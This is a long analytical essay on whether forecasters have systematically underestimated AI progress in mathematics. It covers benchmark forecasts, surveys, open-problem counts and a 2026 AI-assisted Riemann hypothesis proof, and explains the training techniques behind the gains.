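On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, probably more than people have ever written in the language. The next day independent mathematicians used several proof checkers to confirm that every step was valid.

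Days before the announcement, the central estimate on Metaculus for the year of a solution was 2035, according to *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* (Häggström, 2026). In July it had been in the 2040s. About a month before the announcement, Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, suggested 2050, but this may have been a casual remark and it came without a probability distribution.

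Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, says that treating the Metaculus figure as a forecast made in November is slightly unfair, because many users enter a number and don't come back to update it. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, but this helps only if enough people make new ones. Mowshowitz suggests that the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though nowhere near 2026.

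The size of the shift since July supports this. The central estimate moved at least five years earlier in four months, so some people were updating, and those who had updated most recently probably expected a solution before 2035. Looking only at forecasts made after 6 October, when the zeta function result became public, would give a better picture of what the crowd believed.

Another forecast from the autumn was more up to date. Williams reports that after the Navier–Stokes result, the Forecasting Research Institute's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that someone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Five problems remained, so the forecast averages about 2% for each. A 10% forecast is a much smaller error than the Metaculus date suggests.

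Claude gave a far lower figure, 0.05%, when someone asked it for the chance of an AI proof within 40 days, and it described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. The log score for 0.05% is 7.6, compared with 2.3 for a forecast of 10%. When Claude reviewed the forecast, it said its main error was failing to consider why anyone would ask, since the question itself was a sign that a proof might already exist.

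Alpöge's timeline begins with OpenAI's announcement on 6 October and ends with a proof of a more general form of the hypothesis on 16 November, 41 days later. Forecasters outside Anthropic could not test the Claude models involved, which were internal to the company. They could see the October theorem, but they could not have known that a mathematician with a stronger model was already building on related ideas.

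The Metaculus question also covered solutions by people. Alessandro Maria Masullo had written a draft proof of more than 900 pages without AI assistance and shared it with other mathematicians months earlier. Masullo says the manuscript has a number of problems and is far from ready, so the proof may not be correct. If it is, a forecaster could have predicted a date nine years too late even without misjudging AI.

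Häggström, who is also a mathematician, writes that the proof came as a huge surprise to most people, despite everything that had happened earlier in the year. Some observers replied that the problem must simply have been easier than expected. People had said much the same about MATH after Minerva. The explanation is harder to accept for a problem that specialists had studied for more than 150 years than for a benchmark that few people had tried. Even if it is true, forecasters still misjudged how soon AI would solve the problem. (Afterwards the price of an early resolution of P versus NP rose so sharply that Mowshowitz thought the market had overreacted.)

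### Thirty-two of the hundred most-discussed problems

Famous solutions attract attention, so a list of them could exaggerate progress. In December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) took a more systematic approach, ranking open problems by how often papers mention them and counting how many had been resolved. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the record for a single year was four.

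A forecast based on AI Impacts' half-life of 100 years would have done reasonably well for three decades and then been far too low within six months. At that rate, about 21 of 100 open problems should be solved in 34 years, which is consistent with fewer than 32 between 1992 and 2025. The expected number in six months is 0.35, and the actual number was about 90 times as high.

Among the top 300 problems, a fifth of the AI results were counterexamples, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade, so a focus on easy refutations does not explain the result. Leech and colleagues found that about a fifth of the results in the October release, 78 of 372, were counterexamples.

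The count depends on how the problems are ranked, however. Ranking them by how often papers mention them favours problems that are old, easy to name and useful as assumptions in other work, which are not necessarily the most important or difficult. ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) instead uses language models to compare pairs of problems by importance, including scientific impact and reach across fields. The October release included apparent proofs for 90 of those 500, or 18%. That figure covers one company's results on one day, so it does not contradict the 32%.

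The 32 resolutions are also not independent, so they represent fewer than 32 separate advances. Four other papers in the October release cite the theorem on the zeta function. The solution of Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions (which asks whether an algorithm can always tell if an equation has a solution in fractions) relies on two more new results from the release.

The total also combines problems that AI solved almost alone with ones that people solved with heavy AI assistance. A forecaster who predicted only what AI would do by itself should therefore compare that prediction with a number smaller than 32.

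## The case that the record is mixed and forecasters learn

The opposing view accepts that forecasters badly underestimated progress on MATH in 2021 and on open problems in 2026, but denies that such cases reveal a lasting bias. People remember them because they were surprising, and several depended on a single event, such as Google's publication of Minerva. Forecasters who had recent results often did well. If this view is right, someone who moved every forecast earlier would start predicting progress too soon.

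### Larger samples of AI forecasts

Larger collections of AI forecasts are less clearly biased in one direction than the famous misses. In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach various milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked their dates some years later and found that they had predicted six milestones too early and six too late. Only one outcome fell outside the researchers' 90% intervals (they had been confident that AI would beat people at the video game Angry Birds). Twelve well-calibrated 90% intervals would produce about one such miss on average.

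The analysis of Metaculus forecasts that made Lifland cautious in 2022 covered 259 questions about AI. The numeric forecasts showed no consistent bias in either direction, although the community was too confident in them. On yes-or-no questions, the community expected more developments than occurred.

Open Philanthropy, a funder of AI research, commissioned forecasts of AI progress from Metaculus. Its own staff later checked the percentile of each forecast at which the outcome fell. They found no evidence of bias across all the questions together, but the results for benchmark questions differed significantly from those for questions about computing power and publication counts. An average over all the questions can therefore hide errors in opposite directions. So can the even split in the 2016 survey, where researchers underestimated progress in language and overestimated it in robotics.

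A small sample can also make forecasters look worse than they are. According to Mühlbacher and Scoblic of Metaculus, a claim that the site's yes-or-no forecasts about AI were close to chance held only for a small subset of the questions, and the community clearly beat simple baselines across all its AI questions. But a forecaster can be accurate enough to beat a baseline and still tend to err in one direction.

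These samples are evidence against the claim that people underestimate AI progress in general. They are weaker evidence against the narrower claim about mathematics, because few of the questions were mathematical and nearly all resolved before 2024.

### The forecasts for June 2023

The best evidence that forecasters learn comes from the year after Minerva. In July 2022, Steinhardt's research group spent an hour forecasting the best MATH score as of 30 June 2023. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022) gives the reasoning.

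The group used several methods to make its forecast. The record had risen by about 2.9 points a month since March 2021, and at that rate it would reach 85.1%. But scores on other benchmarks had usually slowed after a first large jump, so Steinhardt guessed that progress would continue at 60% of the earlier pace, which gave 71%. A list of easy improvements to Minerva also suggested about 71%. Steinhardt estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress, based on how often laboratories published major language models and mathematics papers. Another consideration was that Steinhardt had underestimated progress before and should perhaps aim higher.

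Based on these considerations, Steinhardt arrived at a median of 71%. After seeing that the Metaculus median was 74%, Steinhardt raised the forecast to 73%, with a 10% chance of a result below 55% and a 10% chance of one above 90%. The result was 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast. The record had risen at about 55% of its earlier pace, close to the 60% assumed in the forecast.

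Both medians were a few points too high. Steinhardt's last adjustment, towards the Metaculus crowd, had moved his forecast slightly further from the result. A stronger correction for past underestimation would have increased the error.

Hypermind's July median was 64.1%, which was 5.5 points too low. Steinhardt still judged Hypermind's final forecast for MATH better than the other two, because it was narrower and included the result. The Hypermind forecasters did much worse on MMLU, the set of multiple-choice exams. Their July median there was 72.5%, although Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing models should already give about 74%. GPT-4 later scored 86.4%.

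The superforecasters have no forecast for 2023 to score, because their tournament asked only about 2024 and 2030. In August 2023, the Metaculus crowd gave a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile. If the crowd was right, the superforecasters' forecasts were too low or too narrow even after Minerva. Planned Obsolescence therefore credits machine learning researchers, rather than superforecasters, with improving.

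Longer-range forecasts were less accurate, though far better than those of 2021. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd expected a score of 88% on MATH by June 2025, whereas the Hypermind contest had forecast 52% a year earlier. By the start of 2025 the record was already 94.8%, nearly 7 points above the Metaculus forecast. That gap matters more near the top of the scale than it would in the middle, because the best system got only 5.2% of the problems wrong, less than half the 12% the crowd had expected.

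### Before and after o3

A survey at the end of 2024 predicted the best FrontierMath score a year later almost exactly. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) ran the survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts*, for AI Digest, which publishes explainers about AI. (Lifland is the forecaster who had underestimated progress on MATH in 2021.) They asked people to predict several AI results for the end of 2025. Of the 421 respondents, 353 answered the question about FrontierMath. Their median forecast was 40%, and Epoch AI reports that the best score was 40.7%.

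The survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. At first, respondents read that the best score on FrontierMath was 2%. In the second half of December, OpenAI announced o3, a model with a reported score of about 24%. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 of the scored respondents made their forecasts before the announcement and 275 after it. Epoch AI puts the first group's median about 30 points below the result and the second group's about 10 points above it.

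| | Before o3 | After o3 | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score so far | 2% | 24% | – |
| Median forecast for the end of 2025 | about 10% | about 50% | 40% |
| Result minus forecast (points) | about +30 | about −10 | +0.7 |

The overall median was therefore accurate partly by chance, because it depended on when people filled in the form. If the survey had closed in mid-December, the result would have been four times the forecast, and the survey would have become another well-known case of underestimation. The o3 announcement alone took the record past the first group's median, a year before the date they were forecasting. If the survey had opened in January, people might now cite it as a case of hype.

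The respondents who had seen o3's score may have forecast too high because that score, 24%, came from OpenAI's own testing. The survey was resolved using Epoch AI's tests, which often give lower figures and put o3 at 18.7%. Someone who expected the best score to double would have forecast 48% from OpenAI's figure and 37% from Epoch AI's.

Forecasts for MATH were also far too low shortly before Minerva and good shortly after it. Forecasters evidently respond quickly to a large jump after seeing it. That is a skill, but people who rely on a forecast can't know whether a jump is about to happen, so a fair assessment has to include the forecasts made just before one.

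The respondents were not typical forecasters either. The organisers promoted the survey on Twitter, through a mailing list and among people they knew, according to AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far*. Some respondents probably found it because they followed AI researchers who had shared their own forecasts. Of the respondents, 73% said they had worked on or studied AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters gave at least a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

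The scores within the survey give little support to the idea that it did well because it recruited people who expected fast progress. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 made higher forecasts for FrontierMath than the others, but they scored slightly worse across the survey's five benchmarks, by a margin that chance could easily explain. Still, even the more cautious respondents may have expected faster progress than most people did, so the comparison cannot show how a representative group would have done.

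Some respondents also gave an 80% credible interval. For FrontierMath, 76.5% of the 132 valid intervals contained the result. That is close to 80%, but calibration can only be judged over many different questions, and all 132 people were forecasting the same number. If the score had been 60%, many of the same intervals would have missed it. The people who gave an interval may also have been more careful than the rest.

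### Forecasts that were too fast

People have overestimated AI in mathematics since the field began. In November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a speech, written with Allen Newell, to a meeting of operations researchers in Pittsburgh. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem". It also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion, that one would write music of real aesthetic value and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

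They had some evidence, because they and J. C. Shaw had already written a program that found proofs of theorems, although they warned that there were still very few successful programs of this kind. They wrongly assumed that progress from these first results would be quick.

No computer had proved an important new theorem by November 1967. How far off Simon and Newell's prediction was depends on what counts as "important". If any new theorem of some interest counts, computers had proved one by the end of the century, and the prediction was about 30 years too early. If only a famous problem counts, it was nearly 59 years too early, since OpenAI announced its solution of the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. Either error is at least as large as that of the AI researchers who, in 2024, expected such a solution in about 2054.

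The mathematician Richard Bellman objected at once in *Letter to the Editor—On “Heuristic Problem Solving,” by Simon and Newell* (1958), where he mockingly offered would-be prophets a "Principle of Optimism", which was never to make negative predictions. In *Letter to the Editor—Reply* (1958), Simon and Newell wrote that Bellman had called their predictions incorrect, irresponsible and sensationalist. Simon never gave up the predictions, and in an email exchange about where the chess prediction had first appeared (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called the set "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again in the same position.

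Later writers used the episode as a warning. Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) suggested that the people who know most about AI may be so excited by its advances that they understate the difficulties. A forecaster who accepted this would have had reason to distrust high forecasts for MATH a year later.

The AI Digest survey includes a more recent overestimate. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems, the median forecast was 88% and the best score was 80.9%. Respondents argued that companies were working hard to raise their scores on this test, and that scores tend to climb quickly once they start rising. Epoch AI finds these arguments sound and is puzzled that the score did not come closer to 90%. The starting figure may again partly explain the overestimate. After o3's announcement, respondents could see a score of 71.7%, but Binksmith and colleagues later disallowed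 it because OpenAI had taken the best of five attempts at each problem.

The SWE-bench result was the exception in the survey, however. The best scores on the other four benchmarks, including FrontierMath, were above the median forecasts, though two of them only barely.

Specialists, too, overestimated progress. In May 2025, the Epoch AI analyst who later wrote up the survey expected the best FrontierMath score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast. About three-quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level, so it seemed that a model able to solve most graduate problems would score near 75%. The analyst now thinks the difficulty levels poorly predicted which problems AI could solve, and that o3's sudden rise had too much influence on the forecast.

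The heads of AI companies have tended to give dates that were somewhat early. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes two predictions. In late 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single person by the end of 2025, which is hard to defend now. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be broadly better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, and that date has not yet passed.

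Todd considers such leaders only slightly too optimistic, because what they expected within six months usually happened within six to 18, though that is up to three times as long as they expected. Todd also estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress that Lifland co-wrote. The scenario described what its authors thought was the single most likely course of events, but their median forecast was slower, so comparing events with the scenario overstates their error.

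Few of these predictions concerned mathematics, and most people would have thought them extreme at the time. They show that some people expected too much of AI, but the larger groups still mostly expected too little.

### How people choose questions and remember answers

People usually write forecasting questions about benchmarks on which AI still scores badly, since a saturated benchmark leaves little to predict. The record score on a benchmark also cannot fall. When the Hypermind crowd forecast 12.7% on MATH, the record score was 6.9%, so the forecast could be at most 5.8 points too high but as much as 87.3 points too low.

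Sudden jumps in benchmark scores can make a perfect forecaster look biased. Suppose the best score on each of ten benchmarks is 10%, and each score has a 60% chance of staying there for a year and a 40% chance of jumping to 50%. A forecaster who knows these odds should give a median of 10% every time. On average, six of the forecasts will be exactly right, four will be 40 points too low and none will be too high. Anyone who looked only at the medians would see strong evidence of underestimation.

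Scores can rise but not fall, so the result had little room to land below the forecast. This excuses some of the Hypermind crowd's large average error, but not its overconfidence. Forecasters can allow for this asymmetry by setting the upper end of their interval high enough to give a large jump a realistic probability. The crowd did not, since the MATH result fell outside its 90% interval.

Benchmarks chosen for their low scores may also be ones where progress will be unusually fast, since some first scores are low partly because little work has gone into raising them, as was true of MATH. Such benchmarks may therefore make AI progress as a whole look faster than it is. But forecasters could see the low scores too and should have allowed for this effect, so it does not explain why they were wrong about the questions they were asked.

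Selective retelling is a more serious problem for the case for systematic underestimation. If a perfectly calibrated person makes 40 independent forecasts, about two outcomes will land above the 95th percentile by luck. If people repeat those two stories and forget the other 38, the forecaster gets a reputation for underestimating progress. Vivid cases can affect readers strongly. One commenter on Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022), which reported Minerva's surprise result, felt gloomier about AI after reading it than after any other post on the same website that year, "perhaps for no particularly good reason".

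People remember Simon and Newell's prediction and the Hypermind forecast because both were spectacularly wrong. Commentators are less likely to repeat Steinhardt's successful forecast of 2023, because it makes a duller story. Someone who collected only famous failures from before 2000 might conclude that forecasters always expect too much of AI.

Reviewing forecasts before their deadlines creates a further bias. If a question asks for the best score at the end of 2026, a result in April can show that the median forecast was too low, because the best score cannot fall, but no one can know that the median was too high until the year ends. A review written before the deadline will therefore contain all the forecasts shown to be too low so far and none that will prove too high. Todd published such a review in October 2026. It includes one forecast, of AI companies' revenue, that may yet prove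 too high, but a reader in October could not have known that.

### Questions fixed in advance

The expert panel that Todd joined is the best reply to the argument from selection. The Forecasting Research Institute chose the panel's questions in 2025, before anyone knew the answers, so no question was picked because of its answer. It put them to hundreds of people. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote more than 460,000 words about their reasons over the first three. Despite this care, their FrontierMath forecasts for the end of 2026 proved far too low.

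A lack of fresh data does not excuse the panel either, because by August 2025 forecasters could take into account both o3 and the olympiad gold medals. Most still expected less than Todd's 32% for the end of 2026, whereas the AI Digest respondents had forecast 40% for a date a year earlier, with about seven months' less evidence. Some forecasters had evidently learned from o3, but most of the panel had not. The usual explanation, that nobody could have foreseen a sudden jump, is also weaker because another group had already published a higher forecast.

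The panel's record includes more than that one question. Most members also expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and Todd thinks they have been right so far. Several of the panel's misses in other fields came from the same improvement in AI models, so they are weaker evidence against it than their number suggests. The FrontierMath forecast still counts in full, because later results cannot lower the record score.

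Todd's forecasts give some support to both sides. In three of five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within Todd's interval, and the other two forecasts were much too slow. In 2025 Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. Todd reports correcting this by the end of the year and forecasting more accurately since. If other forecasters learn in the same way, a correction based on the errors of 2025 may already be too large for today's forecasts.

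### What a fair sample would contain

A fair test would choose its questions by a rule set in advance that leaves no room for discretion. It could include every mathematics benchmark published in a given year, regardless of initial scores, and open problems drawn at random from a published list. Owain Evans suggested part of this in 2022, when he proposed plotting how scores on many benchmarks had risen since the papers that introduced them. Such a plot would include the now-forgotten benchmarks on which scores rose little.

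The same people would then forecast full distributions for several dates and repeat this at regular intervals, whether or not a company had just announced a new model. The organisers would separate forecasts made before each announcement from those made after it. They would score the forecasts only after every deadline had passed, so that an event that failed to happen counted as much as one that came early. They would also fix the test conditions in advance, since the o3 figures show that a starting score measured one way can mislead people about a result measured another way.

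Such a sample would have to be large. If the true share of outcomes above forecasters' medians were 70%, rather than the 50% expected without bias, about 47 independent questions would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes the usual two-sided test at the 5% level. The 2022 tournament had only 38 resolved questions, and most were about other subjects. Questions about AI mathematics are also seldom independent. If they came in related groups of three, Metaculus' rough correction would count each group as one and a half questions, so the organisers would need about 94 questions.

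## Whether the misses share a cause

Misses that share a cause are weaker evidence of systematic underestimation than misses with separate causes. If a single invention caused all the large misses, forecasters were in effect surprised only once, and those who now know about it may have little left to correct. If several unrelated improvements caused them, the bias is more likely to continue.

The usual explanation is that forecasters gave too little weight to two techniques, reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards and test-time compute. This fits the results of 2024 and 2025 well, but it accounts for less than half of the 2022 miss on MATH. In 2026, faster progress in an older part of AI training also seems to have mattered a great deal.

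### How the two techniques work

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, a stage they call pretraining. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards. With verifiable rewards, it works roughly as follows:

1. Developers collect problems whose solutions a program can check.
2. The model writes many solutions to each problem.
3. The program checks the final answers or, for formal proofs, every step.
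4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that solutions like those that passed become more likely, and solutions like those that failed become less likely.
5. The improved model tries again, often on harder problems.

Suppose a model has two methods for a certain kind of problem and uses each half the time. The first method works 60% of the time and the second 20%, so the model solves 40% of the problems. Three-quarters of its correct solutions use the first method, so if developers train it to imitate only its correct solutions, it will use the first method about three-quarters of the time and solve 50%. A second round raises this to 56%. The model improves without anyone writing a solution or telling it which method is better.

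In this example, the gains stop at 60% unless the model finds a better method by chance. The technique also needs some correct solutions to learn from. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, it has only a 6% chance of producing a correct solution in 64 attempts. This may be one reason the technique looked unpromising for hard mathematics in 2021.

Test-time compute is the computation a finished model uses to answer a question. A model does roughly the same amount of computation for each word it writes, so one way to use more is to let it reason at length in writing, so it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, works this way. In an example from Understanding AI's *OpenAI just unleashed an alien of extraordinary ability*, o1 wrote about 800 words of reasoning before producing a short computer script. The other way is to make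 many attempts and choose among them using a vote, a judge or a proof checker.

The techniques help each other because reinforcement learning can teach a model to use long reasoning well. Developers can also lengthen a model's reasoning in other ways, such as training it on worked examples, according to *Inference Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025). The paper adds that researchers had still tested these methods mainly in mathematics.

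### Minerva in 2022

Google built Minerva by training PaLM, a general language model, on a further 38.5 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from mathematical web pages and scientific papers. Programs that collect web text often strip out the code for formulas, but Lewkowycz and colleagues kept it so the model could learn from the equations as well as the prose. For each MATH problem, they showed the model four worked examples, had it write many solutions with the reasoning before the answer, and submitted the most common answer.

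| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest model voted over 64 solutions, and the smaller two over 256.

Voting helps because a problem usually has one correct answer and many possible wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. In 64 attempts, the correct answer gets about 26 votes and each wrong answer about six, so the correct answer almost always wins. Voting can also make things worse. If 45% of the attempts instead give the same wrong answer, voting lowers the chance of getting the correct answer from 40% to about a third.

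Minerva used no reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, but it did use voting, which is a form of test-time compute, so the usual explanation accounts for part of the 2022 miss. Without voting, Minerva would have scored 33.6%, still 20.9 points above the crowd's forecast. Voting added the other 16.7 points, or 44% of the 37.6-point error. This split is somewhat arbitrary, because the gain from voting depends on how good the model already is.

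Most of the rest came from the mathematical text. Size alone did little, since the largest PaLM had about 360 times as many parameters as the record-holding version of GPT-2 but scored less than two points higher. The 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4%, while GPT-3, with about three times as many parameters, had scored 5.2%.

Hendrycks and colleagues were therefore right that model size alone would not be enough. But researchers found what else was needed within about 16 months, which few forecasters had expected.

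In the late summer of 2021, forecasters had some reason to expect gains from further training on specialised text, which had already worked well for computer code. The main papers on written reasoning and voting came out later, mostly in 2022, so hardly anyone could have predicted those methods. Forecasters could only have allowed for the chance that somebody would find improvements of this size.

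### The gain of 2023

In June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI researchers had trained further on mathematics. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt divided the gain since Minerva roughly like this:

| Change | Points |
|---|---|
| Better balance between model size and training text | +4 |
| Larger model | +5 |
| More training text | +2 |
| Training on the model's own correct solutions | +8 |
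| Less further training on mathematical text | −1 |
| Total | +18 |

The actual gain was 19.3 points. The individual figures are guesses, since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size. The largest, eight points, is for a step that the researchers did not expect to matter. They had the model write solutions to practice problems, kept those that reached the correct answer and trained the model on them once, intending only to teach it a consistent layout. Steinhardt took the eight-point figure from an earlier paper, in which a similar procedure raised scores on an easier set of problems from 74% to 82%.

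This was one round of sampling, checking and reinforcing, a simple version of learning from verifiable rewards. If forecasters had underestimated progress because they discounted that technique, they should have underestimated it here too. But the forecasts from Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd were a few points too high. Steinhardt had not predicted this training step. The July 2022 forecast had allowed three to ten points for improvements in written reasoning, and Steinhardt was probably thinking of how a model answers rather than how developers train it. The forecast succeeded because it left room for several improvements without depending on any particular one.

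Steinhardt had considered a related idea, a verifier (a second model that judges solutions), but doubted in July 2022 that researchers would easily make an effective one for problems as varied as those in MATH. The OpenAI researchers did so within a year, and it improved on voting by about 10 points. The result did not count because they had used disallowed data in training. If it had counted, the record would have been about 80%, still below Steinhardt's 80th percentile of 84%. Steinhardt's interval was wide enough to allow for improvements the forecast had not listed, so it also allowed for this error about one it had.

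Steinhardt had also forgotten that later models would learn from more text. Forecasters may often overlook data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made pretraining 12 times as efficient, compared with 3.7 times for better designs. They used relatively easy tests and little computing power, so the ratio may differ for the largest models.

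The usual explanation fits the MMLU result of the same year less well. GPT-4 scored 86.4%, far outside the Hypermind forecast, without written reasoning, voting or special training for the test. Steinhardt attributes the gain mostly to model size and training data, which forecasters already knew about.

### Reasoning models and the olympiad

From late 2024 both techniques clearly mattered. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, the more powerful successor to o1. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. This loss is the log score from forecasting, applied to each next piece of text and averaged. But on a general index of ability, GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149. The index is probably Epoch AI's, and if so, the gap is slightly larger than the one between Claude 3.5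 Sonnet and GPT-5. Lorica attributes much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning.

OpenAI's later models fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. OpenAI's progress in that period must therefore have come almost entirely from training after pretraining and from the move to models that reason at length.

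Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looks for the same change in test scores across companies. Epoch combined several mathematics benchmarks into one index and compared curves by how well they predicted later results. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with the reasoning line starting higher and rising two to three times as fast. Two broader measures gave similar results. A fourth measure, in which models get only five attempts at unusual programming tasks, showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

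Epoch AI cannot say which change caused the acceleration, because reinforcement learning, test-time compute and written reasoning all increased within a few months. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed only in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suspects that this was the same effect, delayed. If so, a forecaster who treated the two accelerations as separate surprises would be counting one cause twice.

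AlphaProof, which reached silver level at the 2024 olympiad, is an especially clear example of both techniques. Google DeepMind trained it by reinforcement learning with Lean as the checker, so a correct guess without a valid proof received no reward. During the contest it worked on a problem for up to three days, and it continued to train on variations of that problem as it did so.

OpenAI's 2025 system is a less clear case. Alex Wei, who led the work, wrote in announcing the gold-level result that progress had required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". A program can check the answer to a short problem, but no simple program can check an olympiad proof in English. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Wei said that early signs of improvement on such hard-to-verify tasks had excited the team. The system could reason for around 100 minutes, up from a fraction of a minute for earlier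 models, and used several agents in parallel. Noam Brown said the team would probably not be able to describe the exact techniques.

Some Manifold traders' reasoning complicates the claim that forecasters discounted verifiable rewards. In the spring of 2025, these traders doubted that training on short answers would teach models to write proofs. They understood the technique well, and that understanding led them to lower their forecasts. They were right about the models they could test, but developers had a new method within months.

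The important techniques behind o3's FrontierMath score were already public. OpenAI had released o1 more than two months before the first AI Digest respondents made their forecasts, and they still expected a score of only about 10% by the end of 2025. OpenAI then announced that o3 had scored more than twice that, in what Mark Chen of OpenAI called "aggressive test-time settings". Respondents knew that reasoning models existed but underestimated how well developers could make them perform.

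### Pretraining and agents in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, measured on code it had kept out of their training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. In their fit, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

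*OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据* (2026), Yang Liang's article for the Chinese technology site DoNews, gives some of the values. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, a model began to solve open mathematical problems one after another. If OpenAI measures loss per token in natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 40% at a loss of 0.91 to 47% at 0.76.

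At the old rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 takes nearly seven years, so a model would have reached 0.76 around the start of 2030, counting from GPT-4's release in March 2023. At the new rate, the fall takes just under a year. Even someone who had seen OpenAI's private figures in late 2025 could therefore have extrapolated them and predicted a date several years too late.

Forecasters would also have needed to know which abilities a model with a loss of 0.76 would have. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that researchers can use the loss to forecast a model's general strength after pretraining. Predicting particular abilities is much harder. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that "not one soul upon the Earth predicted which capabilities would fall where" on OpenAI's chart.

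The acceleration may look more dramatic than it was. OpenAI admits that it measured the loss on a small amount of text, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. An anonymous forum user gives another explanation in *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026). OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to build larger pretrained models, while its researchers kept finding improvements. When it solved the problem around March 2026, it could apply two years of research at once. The user thinks this should be the default explanation, though not a certain one. If so, the flat years before 2026 also misled forecasters, because progress had continued without showing up in finished models.

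Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, considers pretraining the main source of the ability behind the mathematical results, and in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) he describes other methods as mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that pretraining creates. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan explains, so its fall in 2026 did not come simply from more of the technique that had produced o1 and o3.

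Evidence from models with openly released weights suggests a more even split. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov compared reasoning models with the same pretraining loss and found that newer ones were still better. At a fixed loss, ability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall (95% interval: 35% to 75%), so about half the progress came from something other than pretraining. Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' private models.

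Agents and long runs also contributed, most obviously to the Navier–Stokes solution, for which OpenAI used 880,000 agent-hours, or about a hundred years of agent time. Most of the later results do not seem to have needed a large team of agents. OpenAI used one agent and one prompt per problem for almost all of the October papers, which suggests that the underlying model had improved. A single agent could still use a lot of test-time compute, since each result cost an estimated $100 to $1,000. The public evidence does not show exactly how much each factor contributed, but pretraining was probably a large part of the cause of the progress in 2026.

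### Causes on the forecasters' side

The technical causes do not explain why forecasters failed to allow for them. Forecasters may have anchored, starting from a number in front of them and adjusting too little. Hypermind's display of the current scores may have encouraged this. In the AI Digest survey, the median forecast for FrontierMath rose about fivefold after o3 raised the record. This fits anchoring, but o3 was also important news that a sensible forecaster would have reacted to. Samotsvety did not use Hypermind's software and made an even lower forecast for MATH, so the display was not the main cause.

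Forecasters also had very little data. In 2021 MATH had one published record and no trend. When the expert panel considered the Millennium problems in 2025, only one had been solved in 25 years. A shortage of data is a good reason for a wide interval but not for a low median, so it is a better explanation of why forecasters should have been uncertain than of why they guessed too low.

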